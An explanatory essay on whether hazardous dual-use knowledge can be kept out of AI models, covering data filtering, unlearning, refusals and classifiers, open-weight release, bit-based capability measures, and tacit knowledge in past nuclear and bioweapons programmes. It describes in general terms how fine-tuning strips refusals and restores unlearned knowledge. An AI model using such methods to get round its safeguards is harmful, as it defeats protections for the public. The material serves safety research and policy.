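# How compact dangerous knowledge is, and whether it can be withheld from AI models

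## What is dangerous knowledge, and where could it be withheld from a model?

In the debate over AI safety, dangerous knowledge is true information or know-how that could help people cause mass harm, above all with biology, chemistry or computers. Most of it is *dual-use knowledge*, which has both legitimate and harmful uses. *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, a research post by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, gives two standard examples. Knowledge of virology could help someone create a vaccine or design a pathogen, and an understanding of software flaws can be used to repair or exploit them.

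*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an *information hazard* as a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and could cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The paper also sorts these hazards into types. The concept predates today's AI and applies to libraries and scientific journals as well as chatbots.

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots, changed the problem because they absorb a large share of the world's published science and will explain it to anyone who asks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, reports that several developers added safeguards to new models during 2025 because they could not confidently rule out that the models would help novices develop weapons. Those safeguards mostly restrict a model's answers. Whether developers could instead control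 what knowledge a model contains is a harder question, and the answer depends on the kind of knowledge.

### Facts, skills and willingness

Celadon, the grey-green glaze on much old Chinese and Korean pottery, is a harmless example of the difference between knowledge, skill and willingness. Its colour comes from a little iron in the glaze, fired in a kiln that is short of oxygen. Anyone can learn that fact quickly and still ruin their pots, because controlling the fire is a skill that takes practice. A potter with both the fact and the skill may still be unwilling to make a fake antique.

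The same division applies to a model. Bengio and colleagues use *capabilities* to mean the tasks a model can perform and how competently it performs them under given conditions. Capabilities depend on both facts and skills but not on willingness, so a model that refuses to discuss a subject may be as capable in it as one that answers freely.

*Uplift* is how much better people do at a task with a model than with other resources, usually the internet. It depends on who the people are and what they could have found anyway. A model that recites the celadon rule gives no uplift to a potter and very little to a beginner with a search engine.

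Whether a method of withholding works may also depend on whether it targets knowledge or willingness. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text on sensitive biology from a model's training material, and the resulting model durably lacked that knowledge. Other groups had removed toxic text to make their models better behaved, but those models sometimes proved easier to push into bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues hypothesise that scientific facts are easier to withhold because they are precise and come from a small number of documents, which a developer can remove, whereas willingness to comply with harmful requests needs no precise knowledge and can be picked up from almost anywhere. The comparison behind this hypothesis is across different models and tests.

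### How a model comes to know something

A language model is a network of simple processing units joined by connections. A number called a *weight* sets the strength of each connection. The weights make up most of the model's *parameters*, the numbers that determine what output it produces from a given input. Everything the model retains from its training is stored in its parameters.

Developers first collect *training data*, largely text from the internet, and clean it by removing duplicates and often some harmful material. During *pretraining*, the model predicts the next fragment of text in billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the errors. According to Bengio and colleagues, pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions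 of dollars. Few organisations can afford to repeat pretraining just to exclude some of the data.

After pretraining comes *fine-tuning*, which is further training on a smaller set of data to suit the model to a purpose. A hospital, for example, might fine-tune a general model on X-ray images. *Refusal training* is fine-tuning in which the developer rewards the model for declining harmful requests. It changes how the model responds but leaves most of what the model learned in pretraining intact.

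The last source of knowledge requires no training. A user can put any text in a request, called the *prompt*, and many systems now add web pages that the model has found with a search tool. The model can use this material immediately, without any change to its weights.

### From a published page to an answer

Suppose a museum puts the celadon rule on its website, and two years later someone asks a chatbot why the glaze is green. Somebody could have blocked the fact at any of five points between the web page and the chatbot's answer.

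The first of the five places to withhold the fact is at publication, when the museum could have left the sentence out. Withholding it there is the only option that also keeps the fact from people who never use a model, but it fails as soon as anyone else prints the fact.

The second is the training data. A developer can use *data filtering*, which here would mean finding and removing every page that explains celadon before pretraining begins. *Deep Ignorance*, a summary of the O'Brien study by EleutherAI, the non-profit research group that led it, argues that a model without knowledge of a dangerous subject is unlikely to be much help with it, even after someone has broken all its refusals. Anthropic calls filtering a blunt instrument, though. It produces one model with one fixed set of knowledge, so a developer who wants a second version for a vetted laboratory has to pay for a second training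 run.

The third point is the weights. The developer can let the model learn about celadon and then try to remove the knowledge, which is called *unlearning*. Or the developer can arrange the training so that everything the model learns about celadon collects in one part of the network, and then delete that part.

Most current safeguards act at the fourth point, the output. Refusal training makes the model decline dangerous questions, and *classifiers*, separate programs that screen prompts and answers, block whatever gets past the refusals. Anthropic concedes that these safeguards do not change the knowledge stored in its own models. A determined user may still find a wording that elicits it.

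The fifth is access to search and other outside text. A model that never saw the museum's page in training can still read it if a search tool fetches it or a user pastes it in. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models did well on biology questions when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. A company that runs its own model can restrict the search tool. O'Brien and colleagues also propose that providers give only trusted users access to a library of dual-use material through this tool. They add that if a search tool can find the harmful text, a person could use the same tool without the model, so the model probably adds little uplift.

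A model can also acquire knowledge from another model's answers. Developers often train models on such answers, a practice called *distillation*, and Bengio and colleagues cite cases in which about 1,000 of them were enough to fine-tune a highly capable model. Filtering out every web page about celadon would not stop a model from learning about it from chatbot answers on glazes.

### Short to state, or easy to cut away

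To call dangerous knowledge *compact* could mean two things, and they have different consequences.

Calling dangerous knowledge compact could mean that it can be stated briefly, but how briefly depends on the reader. "Fire it in reduction" is a complete instruction to a potter who has the glaze ready, while a beginner would need a chapter. The relevant measure is therefore how much must be added to what a person or model already knows, which researchers can express in bits.

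Calling dangerous knowledge compact could also mean that a developer can remove it and leave the harmless knowledge around it intact. But knowledge can be short to write down and still be hard to separate. A simple edge detector, which finds the outlines of objects in a picture, can be a single three-by-three grid of numbers that a program slides across the image. Yet *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026) uses edge detection as an example of an ability with no natural set of training examples behind it. Photographs of cats and photographs of bridges both teach it, so a developer would have to withhold nearly all the training images to stop an image model from learning it.

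A niche programming language, by contrast, is a large body of knowledge, with enough grammar, libraries and oddities to fill a manual. Anthropic and its partner AE Studio used one as a *proxy*, a harmless body of knowledge that stands in for a hazardous one. They confined what the model learned about the language to a separate group of units, then deleted the group. The model lost the ability about as completely as if it had never trained on the language, and its general performance did not suffer. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) tested removing even larger bodies of knowledge: all of Spanish from a model of 64 million parameters, and the biology in Wikipedia from another of 254 million. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because those two models are tiny by current standards and the Anthropic team measured how well its models predicted text rather than how well they carried out practical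 tasks.

If dangerous knowledge is short to state, removing it from a model may achieve little even when the removal is clean, because one leaked page or pasted paragraph puts it back. The best case for a developer is knowledge that takes long to state and can be removed cleanly, because removing it barely affects harmless users and putting it back takes real work. The worst case resembles edge detection, which is short to state and so bound up with ordinary competence that a model without it would be useless.

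Early evidence is mixed on where biology, chemistry and computer security fall between these cases. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026) describes how standard unlearning tends to damage performance on benign tasks. These tasks share vocabulary and lines of reasoning with hazardous ones, so a change aimed at the hazardous tasks spreads to them through shared weights. Anthropic says that some dual-use capabilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate them cleanly.

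### Why open weights sharpen the question

A company that keeps its model's weights private can tolerate imperfect removal of dangerous knowledge because it can also monitor how people use the model, improve its classifiers when someone gets past them, and ban abusers. An *open-weight model* is one whose parameters anyone can download, run and train further, so its developer gives up those controls on release.

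*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written for the Chinese open-weight developer Z.ai and the safety organisation Concordia AI, calls release one-directional because a company can release a closed model's weights at any time but can never take them back. Hosting sites can remove a file, which deters casual users, but copies survive on private machines. Fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals, and anyone who does this can share the altered model. Users can also weaken refusals unintentionally by fine-tuning on ordinary data.

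*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 post from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), likewise says that refusal training is often easy to reverse for anyone who holds the weights. Of the five points on the museum's path, open release leaves the following.

| Point | How someone withholds the fact | Once the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
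| Publication | The author leaves it out | No change |
| Training data | The developer filters the pages | Holds until someone trains the model on the missing text |
| Weights | The developer unlearns it or deletes a part of the network | Deletion holds up about as well as filtering; unlearned knowledge can return after a little fine-tuning |
| Output | Refusals and classifiers | Fine-tuning removes refusals; users can run the model without classifiers |
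| Search and prompt | The provider restricts the tools | Users connect their own |

There are still good reasons to publish weights. Open models let outside researchers check a developer's claims, hospitals keep patient data on their own machines, and speakers of neglected languages adapt a model when no large company would do it for them. Tse and colleagues also note that running and fine-tuning the largest open models takes a lot of computing power and expertise, so the danger from those models comes mainly from well-resourced groups.

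How urgent this is depends on how far open models trail closed ones, which is now a matter of months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each leading open model's lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first reached its score on a general index of ability. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The lag on the day of release shows no clear trend: 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models, so the lag behind the true frontier could be longer. On a different general index, Epoch AI, a research group, found an average lag of four months between January and May 2026.

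General scores are only a rough guide to hazardous abilities. In computer security, the only dangerous field with direct measurements here, open models lag somewhat further behind closed ones. AISI found that GLM-5.2, a Z.ai model from June 2026, did as well on 70 short tasks as closed models released four months earlier, and as well on longer simulated attacks as one released almost seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, AISI had measured gaps of six to ten months. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an Epoch AI analysis from October 2026, Barry put Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind. AISI treats the gap as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to fix the flaws they find before similar abilities circulate without safeguards. It also warns against applying its cyber figures to other fields, including biology.

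## How can the size of a capability be measured in bits?

A *bit* is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Ten such answers can pick out one thing from 1,024, because each answer halves the remaining possibilities. Bits are useful for studying capabilities because they measure the lengths of prompts, sets of training examples and changes to a model's weights on one scale.

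### Length depends on what the reader has

The genome of phiX174, a virus that infects bacteria and is harmless to people, is 5,386 letters long. DNA has four letters, so each letter takes two bits, and the whole genome takes 10,772 bits to write out. Now suppose someone wants to send the genome to a reader, and both own identical libraries of 1,024 books, one of which contains it. The sender only needs to give that book's number, which takes 10 bits. The reader gets the same 5,386 letters either way, but in the second case the reader's library already contained nearly all the information.

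English works in the same way. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) considers two ways to count the bits in a written description. If the writer and reader share a list of 875 words, each word from it takes 10 bits. Ordinary English prose takes about 1 bit per character if they share a good language model to compress it, since most letters are easy to guess from the ones before. At that rate, "Fire it in reduction", the potter's instruction for celadon, takes about 20 bits, and the chapter a beginner would need takes tens of thousands.

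The mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov gave the general definition in 1965. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. A short program can print the letters AC a million times, but a typical random string of the same length has no program much shorter than itself. The 10,800 bits for phiX174 are an upper limit, because a program can print the genome by storing every letter, and a pattern in the letters might allow a shorter program. The choice of programming language also affects the length, but only by a fixed amount that does not grow with the string.

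### From strings to tasks

A capability is not a single string. Solving grade-school maths problems means handling an endless supply of inputs, and a program that gets nine out of ten right may need far less information than one that never errs. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, adapt Kolmogorov's idea to cover both points. They define a task T by its possible inputs, how likely each input is, its possible outputs, and a rule for scoring an output. A program's score is its average over the inputs. Once someone has chosen a target score, such as 90% of problems solved, three quantities follow:

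- C(T), the *task complexity*, is the length of the shortest program that reaches the target with no outside help.
- C(T|θ), the *conditional task complexity*, is the length of the shortest program that reaches it when the program may use a given model, whose weights are θ.
- C(T) − C(T|θ) is the information that the model holds about the task.

For the maths problems, C(T) is presumably enormous, because the program would have to encode English as well as arithmetic. C(T|θ) may be tiny, because the model supplies both. C(T|θ) can never be larger than C(T), since a program can ignore the model. The information a model holds about a task also can't exceed the number of bits needed to write down the model, give or take a small constant, because combining the short program with the model gives a self-contained program.

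Vergara-Browne and colleagues tested the *superficial alignment hypothesis*, the claim that a language model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining and that later training mainly teaches it how to present them. They used three open models, SmolLM3 (3 billion parameters) and two versions of Olmo3 (7 billion and 32 billion). For most experiments, they used each model as it was after the first stage of pretraining. The tasks were grade-school maths, translation from English to French, and following simple checkable instructions such as "use only lowercase".

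Each program was a Python script plus the data included with it, and standard software libraries did not count toward its size. The shortest programs contained a prompt with a few worked examples. Longer ones contained training examples, compressed with the help of the model, and fine-tuned the model on those examples at run time. The longest contained an *adapter*, a small set of extra weights that the researchers had trained beforehand.

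With no help, the three models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the maths problems. A program of 4,358 bits, or 545 bytes, raised the largest model to 72.2%. Most of those bits were not about maths, because the scripts for the prompt and training-example methods take up 2,832 to 3,704 bits by themselves. That leaves at most about 1,500 bits for information about the task. A program of 151 kilobytes, the size of one photograph in a standard image collection, raised the same model to 78.4%. It was more than 270 times as long as the first program but added only about six points, and much longer programs hardly improved on that.

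Program size varied across the other tasks. For translation, a 3,992-bit program raised the 7-billion-parameter Olmo3's score on BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations, from 22.63 to 34.43. For instruction following, the best scores required programs of slightly more than 1.25 megabytes, which is still tiny compared with the tens of terabytes of text used in pretraining.

### What pretraining and post-training change

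Vergara-Browne and colleagues repeated the maths and instruction tests on SmolLM3 and the smaller Olmo3 to see where the information came from. They tested each model with random weights, after pretraining, and after *post-training*, the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that turn a pretrained model into an assistant.

With random weights, no program tried got Olmo3 above 1.1% in maths. After pretraining, the best program reached 67.6%. But the best programs for pretrained models were long. SmolLM3's maths score levelled off only when the program reached about 6.2 gigabytes, roughly the size of SmolLM3 itself, so using a program that long amounts to replacing every weight. Post-training raised SmolLM3's score from 58.4% to 82.8%, and making the program longer than about 10,000 bits (just over a kilobyte) then made little difference.

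Pretraining, then, made strong performance possible, and post-training greatly shortened the program needed to reach it. However, Vergara-Browne and colleagues point out that the post-training data for both models included material from the maths and instruction tests. Some of the drop in program length may therefore come from practice on the tests themselves.

The result raises the concern that post-training an open-weight model to be generally helpful may also make it easier to reach abilities that nobody set out to improve. The experiments did not test this, because they measured only abilities that the developers wanted.

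### Why every length is an upper bound

Finding a 545-byte program proves that the shortest one is at most 545 bytes, but a 100-byte program might still exist. No general procedure can find the minimum length, because task complexity, like Kolmogorov complexity, is uncomputable. Vergara-Browne and colleagues tried to lower their own upper bounds by combining a few training examples with a few trained weights. They failed, and could not tell whether the bounds were already tight or the method was poor.

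C(T) is harder to estimate, because someone would have to find the shortest maths-solving program that uses no pretrained model, and nobody knows how to do that. The information a model holds about a task is therefore well defined but unmeasured, and all the experimental numbers are for C(T|θ).

These measurements are therefore better evidence of danger than of safety. Finding a short program shows that little added information is needed to bring out an ability, but failing to find one, even after a long search, doesn't show that none exists.

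A different method has produced a far smaller update on the same maths test. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) adjusted a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, which had already been through post-training, by training just 13 numbers. These take up 26 bytes, not counting the code that applies them. The model's score rose from 76% to 91%, though the real gain may be smaller, because another table in the paper puts the model at 88.2% before this training. Stronger evidence comes from the average score over six maths tests, which rose from 40.3% to 50.1% with 13 parameters. Retraining all 7.6 billion parameters raised the average to 55.2%, so the 26 bytes produced about two-thirds of the improvement from full retraining.

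Program length also doesn't measure the work of finding the program. Only an adapter's final size counts, even if training it took hundreds of thousands of examples. A capability with a short description can still take a lot of work to find the first time, but anyone who receives a copy can skip that work.

### Counting bits while a model learns

Another approach counts the information that a model takes in during ordinary fine-tuning, which avoids the search for a shortest program. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) call this measure *excess description length* (EDL) in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*. It is based on *prequential coding*, a way of sending data using a model that improves as the data arrive.

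Suppose two archaeologists have identical copies of a model and photographs of the same pots. Only one knows which of sixteen kilns each pot came from, and she wants to tell her colleague in as few bits as possible. For each photograph, the model assigns a probability to every kiln. If the right kiln has probability p, an efficient code can send the answer in −log₂ p bits, so the message is shorter when the model's guess is better. This number is also the model's *loss*, the error that training is meant to reduce. After each answer, both archaeologists train their copies on it in exactly the same way, so the copies stay identical and the next answer should take fewer bits.

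Suppose there are four pots. The model starts by guessing blindly among sixteen kilns and improves until it has narrowed the choice to two. After training, it still loses 1 bit on each new pot.

| Pot | Probability given to the right kiln | Bits to send the answer | Bits above the final loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/16 | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 1/2 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1/2 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | | 8 | 4 |

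The answers cost 8 bits to send. The finished model would need 4 × 1 = 4 bits for four new pots of the same sort, and training did nothing to remove that remaining uncertainty. EDL is the difference:

EDL = (4 + 2 + 1 + 1) − (4 × 1) = 4 bits

EDL is the sum of the losses on the training examples, each measured just before the model trains on that example, minus the number of examples times the final loss on unseen examples. A developer can compute it from ordinary training records.

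The subtraction excludes memorisation from the count. If someone had assigned the kilns at random, each answer would take 4 bits to encode, the final loss on new pots would also be 4 bits, and EDL would be zero even if the model had memorised the four answers perfectly.

EDL has limits that matter for hazardous knowledge. It depends on the training method, so comparisons are fair only when the method is the same. It measures how much prediction improves, whatever the cause, rather than understanding. It also averages over the whole test. Donoway and colleagues show that a rule that saves 1 bit on 1% of inputs contributes about a hundredth of a bit per example. A narrow but dangerous skill would therefore barely register in a broad test, so measuring it would require a test of that skill alone.

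### Elicitation and teaching

*Elicitation* brings out an ability that a model already has, while *teaching* gives it a new one. The two can look alike from the outside. A model that knows no French and a model that knows French but always answers in English both fail a test that requires French replies, and fine-tuning improves both. Donoway and colleagues argue that the difference matters for safety because people with few resources may be able to elicit an ability, whereas teaching one requires more information.

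Elicitation can take little information because a single example may settle which of several things the model should do. "What is 2 + 2?" has more than one reasonable answer, including "4" and "a simple addition problem". One worked example shows the model which sort of answer to give without teaching it any arithmetic.

A new skill usually has many parts, so Donoway and colleagues compare teaching one to collecting coupons. Someone who draws coupons at random from a set of 50 needs about 225 draws, on average, to collect them all. While important parts of the skill are still missing, each example can help more than the last, so EDL per example may rise before it falls. In elicitation, EDL per example falls from the start, and total EDL is small relative to the improvement. These models of learning are deliberately simple, but experiments can test their predictions.

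*Bits That Count*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), measured capabilities in bits for arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions, instruction following and multi-step reasoning. When a model already had the ability, a few bits in a single example could sometimes unlock a large part of its best performance. Teaching a model an ability it lacked took orders of magnitude more information to reach comparable scores.

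Donoway and colleagues preview an experiment that gives the best evidence that prior knowledge causes the difference. They first taught a model an underlying skill, such as multiplication written with an operator sign. A related task that had behaved like teaching then behaved like elicitation and needed 10 to 100 times less information. In a separate check, randomly shuffling the answers brought EDL close to zero, as the theory requires.

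*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (NeurIPS 2025) measured how many of a model's parameters have to change to elicit a capability. The experimenters picked parameters at random and trained only those. Training 10 to 100 parameters recovered up to half of the performance gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. At 16 bits each, 100 parameters take up 200 bytes. That seems too little to contain a skill such as reasoning through a problem, so most of the skill must already have been in the model.

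Some of these gains may overstate what the model has learned. A pretrained model can fail a maths test because it doesn't put its answer where the marking program looks for it, and a few bits are enough to fix that. Donoway and colleagues warn that learning the answer format can be mistaken for learning the task, and recommend scoring only the answer itself.

The training method also affects what a small update can do. In the 13-parameter experiment, *reinforcement learning*, which rewards a model for correct answers among its own attempts, reached 91%. *Supervised fine-tuning*, which trains the model to copy worked solutions, reached 83% with the same number of parameters. The advantage reversed when Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, planted random two-digit secrets in some of the training records. Supervised fine-tuning stored 92% of the bits in those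 secrets, and reinforcement learning stored none, because the model rarely guessed a secret and so was rarely rewarded for one. Reinforcement learning can strengthen what a model can already produce with a very small update, but arbitrary facts have to reach the model in some other way, such as through text.

A developer who has tried to withhold an ability can use the same distinction to test whether it is gone. If fine-tuning on a few examples restores the ability, as happens when models relearn what they had unlearned, it was probably still in the model.

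### How much room knowledge takes up

A model's parameters put a hard limit on how many facts it can store. *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) derives this limit by counting. A model with W parameters, each stored in b bits, has at most 2^(bW) possible settings. Each different collection of facts needs its own setting, so the model cannot store more than bW bits of unrelated facts. With the common 16-bit format, the limit is 16 bits per parameter.

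Measured capacities are well below that. Allen-Zhu and Li (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on artificial facts in the form of a thing, an attribute and a value, such as the USA, its capital and Washington D.C. The models stored about 2 bits of such knowledge per parameter when each fact appeared about 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit when each appeared 100 times.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, estimated that models can store about 3.6 bits per parameter. A model that gives the correct value of 2 to the power of 100 may have memorised it or worked it out, so they trained models on random sequences, which contain nothing to work out. A trained model that can compress such a sequence must have stored part of it. Tan and colleagues used a similar method on fine-tuning and measured 3.95 bits per parameter when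 they trained a whole small model, and 2 to 3.4 bits when they trained adapters.

By these estimates, a model with 6.9 billion parameters, the size O'Brien and colleagues used in their data-filtering experiment, can store roughly 13.8 billion bits at 2 bits per parameter, or 24.8 billion at 3.6. One megabyte, which is 8 million bits, would therefore fill between 0.03% and 0.06% of the model's capacity. At 1 bit per character, a megabyte holds about 8 million characters of English, enough for a shelf of books. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) estimates that a founding year takes 9 bits if a model cannot derive it from other facts, so a megabyte could hold nearly 900,000 such dates.

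The true share could be smaller. Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit Inside a Transformer?*, argue that earlier experiments stopped training too soon and tuned it too little. They trained one-layer models on up to 49,920 random facts and found that the necessary width, the number of values the model uses to represent each item, grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts. This does not break the counting limit, because their scaling result leaves out the embedding table, which holds a separate set of numbers for every person, place or thing and so grows as more are added. The models were tiny, so the result may not carry over to large ones.

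Even on the older estimates, a modern model has enough capacity to hold a specialised body of dangerous knowledge. The knowledge isn't necessarily easy to remove just because it takes up a small share of that capacity, since the calculation doesn't show where in the network it is stored.

### No figures for hazardous subjects

No published study appears to have measured the conditional task complexity or EDL of a hazardous capability, or of a proxy for one. The experiments used school maths, translation, reading and other harmless tasks. Vergara-Browne and colleagues suggest applying their framework to unsafe tasks before a developer releases a model's weights. They reason that if a model holds little information about such a task, releasing it does not make the task easier. But their measure of that information includes C(T), which they could not measure for grade-school maths.

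*Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) derives a theoretical lower bound on how much knowledge remains in a model's internal representations after unlearning has suppressed it in the model's answers. The paper gives hazardous biology as one example of knowledge that may remain, but the bound is general and does not give a number of bits for biology.

Experiments on hazardous proxies record how much further training it takes to give a model a withheld ability, but usually in training steps or in *tokens*, the fragments of text a model reads, as O'Brien and colleagues did. Token counts cannot be converted directly to bits, because a token carries almost no information if the model gave it a high probability, but may carry ten bits or more if the probability was low. A researcher who kept the losses from such a run could compute EDL from them, provided the test covered the same material as the training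 text.

Until someone measures a dangerous capability in the same way, the figures for harmless tasks are a poor guide. Grade-school maths is all over the internet, and 545 bytes may be enough only because the model had already learned nearly everything it needed in pretraining. A specialised subject that appears in few documents, or that a developer has filtered out, could need far more.

Defining a task also requires a scoring rule. A computer can mark a sum, check whether a program runs, or check whether an attack on a practice computer system succeeded. In biology and chemistry, the convenient tests are written questions, so a bit count based on them would measure the ability to answer questions. Laboratory work also depends on manual skill, which these tests don't score.

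## How much of a weapon-maker's skill can be written down?

Counting bits works for knowledge that fits into text or a model's weights, but some of what a weapon-maker knows may fit into neither. *Tacit knowledge* is know-how that is hard to write down and that people gain mostly through practice or working with experts. The idea comes from Michael Polanyi, an émigré chemist in mid-twentieth-century Britain, who observed that "we can know more than we can tell". In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, an article in a CIA journal, Dennis traces the idea to politics. Polanyi feared that governments would try to plan research, and if the knowledge essential to research was too personal for a state to possess, only scientists could run science.

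*Explicit knowledge* is what people can put into words or symbols, and so store, copy and send to strangers. MacKenzie, in *Knowing Machines*, defines *tacit knowledge* as knowledge that "has not been (and perhaps cannot be)" made fully explicit. Riding a bicycle is an example, since most people who can do it couldn't explain how. If knowledge just hasn't been written down yet, an AI model may learn it once somebody writes it down, but no amount of text will teach a model something that can't be written down.

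Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, an October 2026 essay from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, describe three types, a division that draws on the work of the sociologist Harry Collins. A pottery has all of them:

- *Weak* tacit knowledge is expert judgement that people could write down but mostly haven't. An old potter may know that one kiln runs hot at the back and never mention it, because nobody has asked.
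- *Somatic* tacit knowledge is in the body, like the feel for centring clay on a wheel.
- *Communal* tacit knowledge belongs to a group. The people who dig the clay, mix the glaze and fire the kiln have adapted to one another over the years, and none of them could describe the whole process.

Physicists met the problem in the 1930s with the cyclotron, an early particle accelerator. Its inventor, Ernest Lawrence, and his group at Berkeley published many papers about it, but Dennis reports that other laboratories often failed to build one until they hired somebody from Berkeley. MacKenzie credits Collins above all with showing what such cases mean for science. If experiments depend on skills that pass from person to person, competence spreads more slowly than published papers do and can die out if nobody practises it.

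But a task can come to require less tacit knowledge. When PCR, now the standard method for copying DNA, was new, each laboratory relied on one technician with "golden hands" who could make it work. Manufacturers later built much of that skill into a machine, and Dennis notes that today's users only need to learn to use the machine.

### Copying the bomb

The classic argument that weapons depend on tacit knowledge is about nuclear design. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* that if design work stopped and the designers died without training successors, the bomb would be partly uninvented. Later designers would have the documents but would need to reinvent much of the skill.

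Part of their evidence comes from the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos, where physicists badly underestimated the job. In 1942 its future director, Robert Oppenheimer, thought that about six physicists could probably solve the theoretical problems. The first plan for the laboratory had room for 43 people, including secretaries. Less than three years later, it had about 3,000 technical staff, largely because practical matters were harder than they had looked.

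MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and former staff of nuclear weapons laboratories. By the late 1980s, designers had computer programs of up to a million lines, but they still relied on judgement to know when to trust the results. New designers with a relevant physics background took five years to become useful and perhaps ten to finish their training. One designer had tried to put everything into a classified textbook but gave up because the knowledge was "too dynamic".

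These witnesses had an interest in saying that judgement comes only from testing, because that is also an argument for continuing the tests. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge that some of the testimony was part of a campaign against a ban on nuclear tests. The interviewees had also mostly worked on highly refined weapons, which may need more judgement than crude ones.

Attempts to copy existing designs provide evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's testimony. In June 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a Los Alamos physicist spying for the Soviet Union, handed over a detailed description of the American bomb. Mackenzie and Spinardi point out in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* that Soviet designers set out only to copy it and still took four years, slightly longer than the Americans took to make the original. Britain's copy also took longer than the original, though several British scientists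 had worked at Los Alamos.

The Soviet delay can also be explained by the need to build a nuclear industry in a country ruined by war. Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, didn't face that obstacle and had all the written knowledge from Los Alamos, but its first two tests failed. Dennis adds that its staff were trying new materials and techniques, so some of the failure may have come from ambition. Iraq later bought much of the equipment it needed and searched the open literature thoroughly, but after about fifteen years it still had no bomb by 1991. A shortage of skilled people and an Israeli air raid on its reactor both held it back.

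No single case is conclusive, but together they strongly suggest that documents alone are not enough to build a weapon. MacKenzie and Spinardi compare tacit knowledge to friction, which slows a programme without stopping it, and Dennis similarly calls the lack of tacit knowledge a "show slower" rather than a show stopper. MacKenzie and Spinardi give three reasons not to overstate the effect: later programmes know that the task is possible, civilian nuclear industries teach some of the same skills, and nobody can rule out a crude short cut.

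### A Soviet handover

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a scholar of biodefence, extended the argument to biology in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), based partly on interviews with former Soviet and American weapons scientists. She argues that biology depends even more on experience than physics does, because living organisms change and react to how people handle them. She puts Soviet spending at about $35 billion over sixty years and American spending at $700 million over twenty-seven, and judges that neither country's results matched its spending.

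In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley describes a Russian institute's transfer of an anthrax weapon to a factory at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan. The factory received samples and extensive written instructions, but its staff could not produce the weapon until a team from the institute came to work alongside them. Adapting the process to the new site took another three years, for a total of five, and the result differed from the original. This is stronger evidence than the nuclear cases because the factory already had the documents and the material but lacked the designers' help.

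How a programme treats its people also affects whether skill spreads. According to the Arms Control Association's *Playing Offense and Defense on Biological Weapons* (2015), a book review, Soviet leaders kept scientists apart to preserve secrecy, and some scientists invented results to avoid punishment. The American programme, which predated the treaty banning biological weapons, encouraged scientists to mix with colleagues in other laboratories, universities and industry.

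Contact between scientists does not seem to have been decisive, because the Americans should then have done much better. *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3* (Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016), a set of reviews of the same book, describes the American programme as weak, poorly coordinated and low priority. The Soviet Union was inefficient but still produced hundreds of tons of anthrax bacteria. In this literature, then, "failure" often means a poor return on a huge investment, and that return may still be dangerous.

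### Aum Shinrikyo

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, dedicated staff and strong motivation. In *Aum Shinrikyo's biological weapons efforts*, Bleek calls its biological weapons programme the most extensive yet found outside a state. But Rosenau (2001) concludes in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program* that the cult failed to make a biological weapon capable of mass casualties. Its chemical programme did produce the nerve agent sarin. GSN's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) reports that the cult's two sarin attacks, in 1994 and 1995, killed 20 people and made thousands ill.

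Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, led the study behind *Aum Shinrikyo* (Yuki, Hough and colleagues, 2011), which drew on interviews and correspondence with former leaders of the cult. He attributed the contrast between the cult's biological and chemical work to the kind of skill each required. Biology required a "hands-on feel", while someone with the right training in chemistry could "follow the recipe". Because that training was a condition, even the chemical success doesn't show that a recipe is enough for a beginner.

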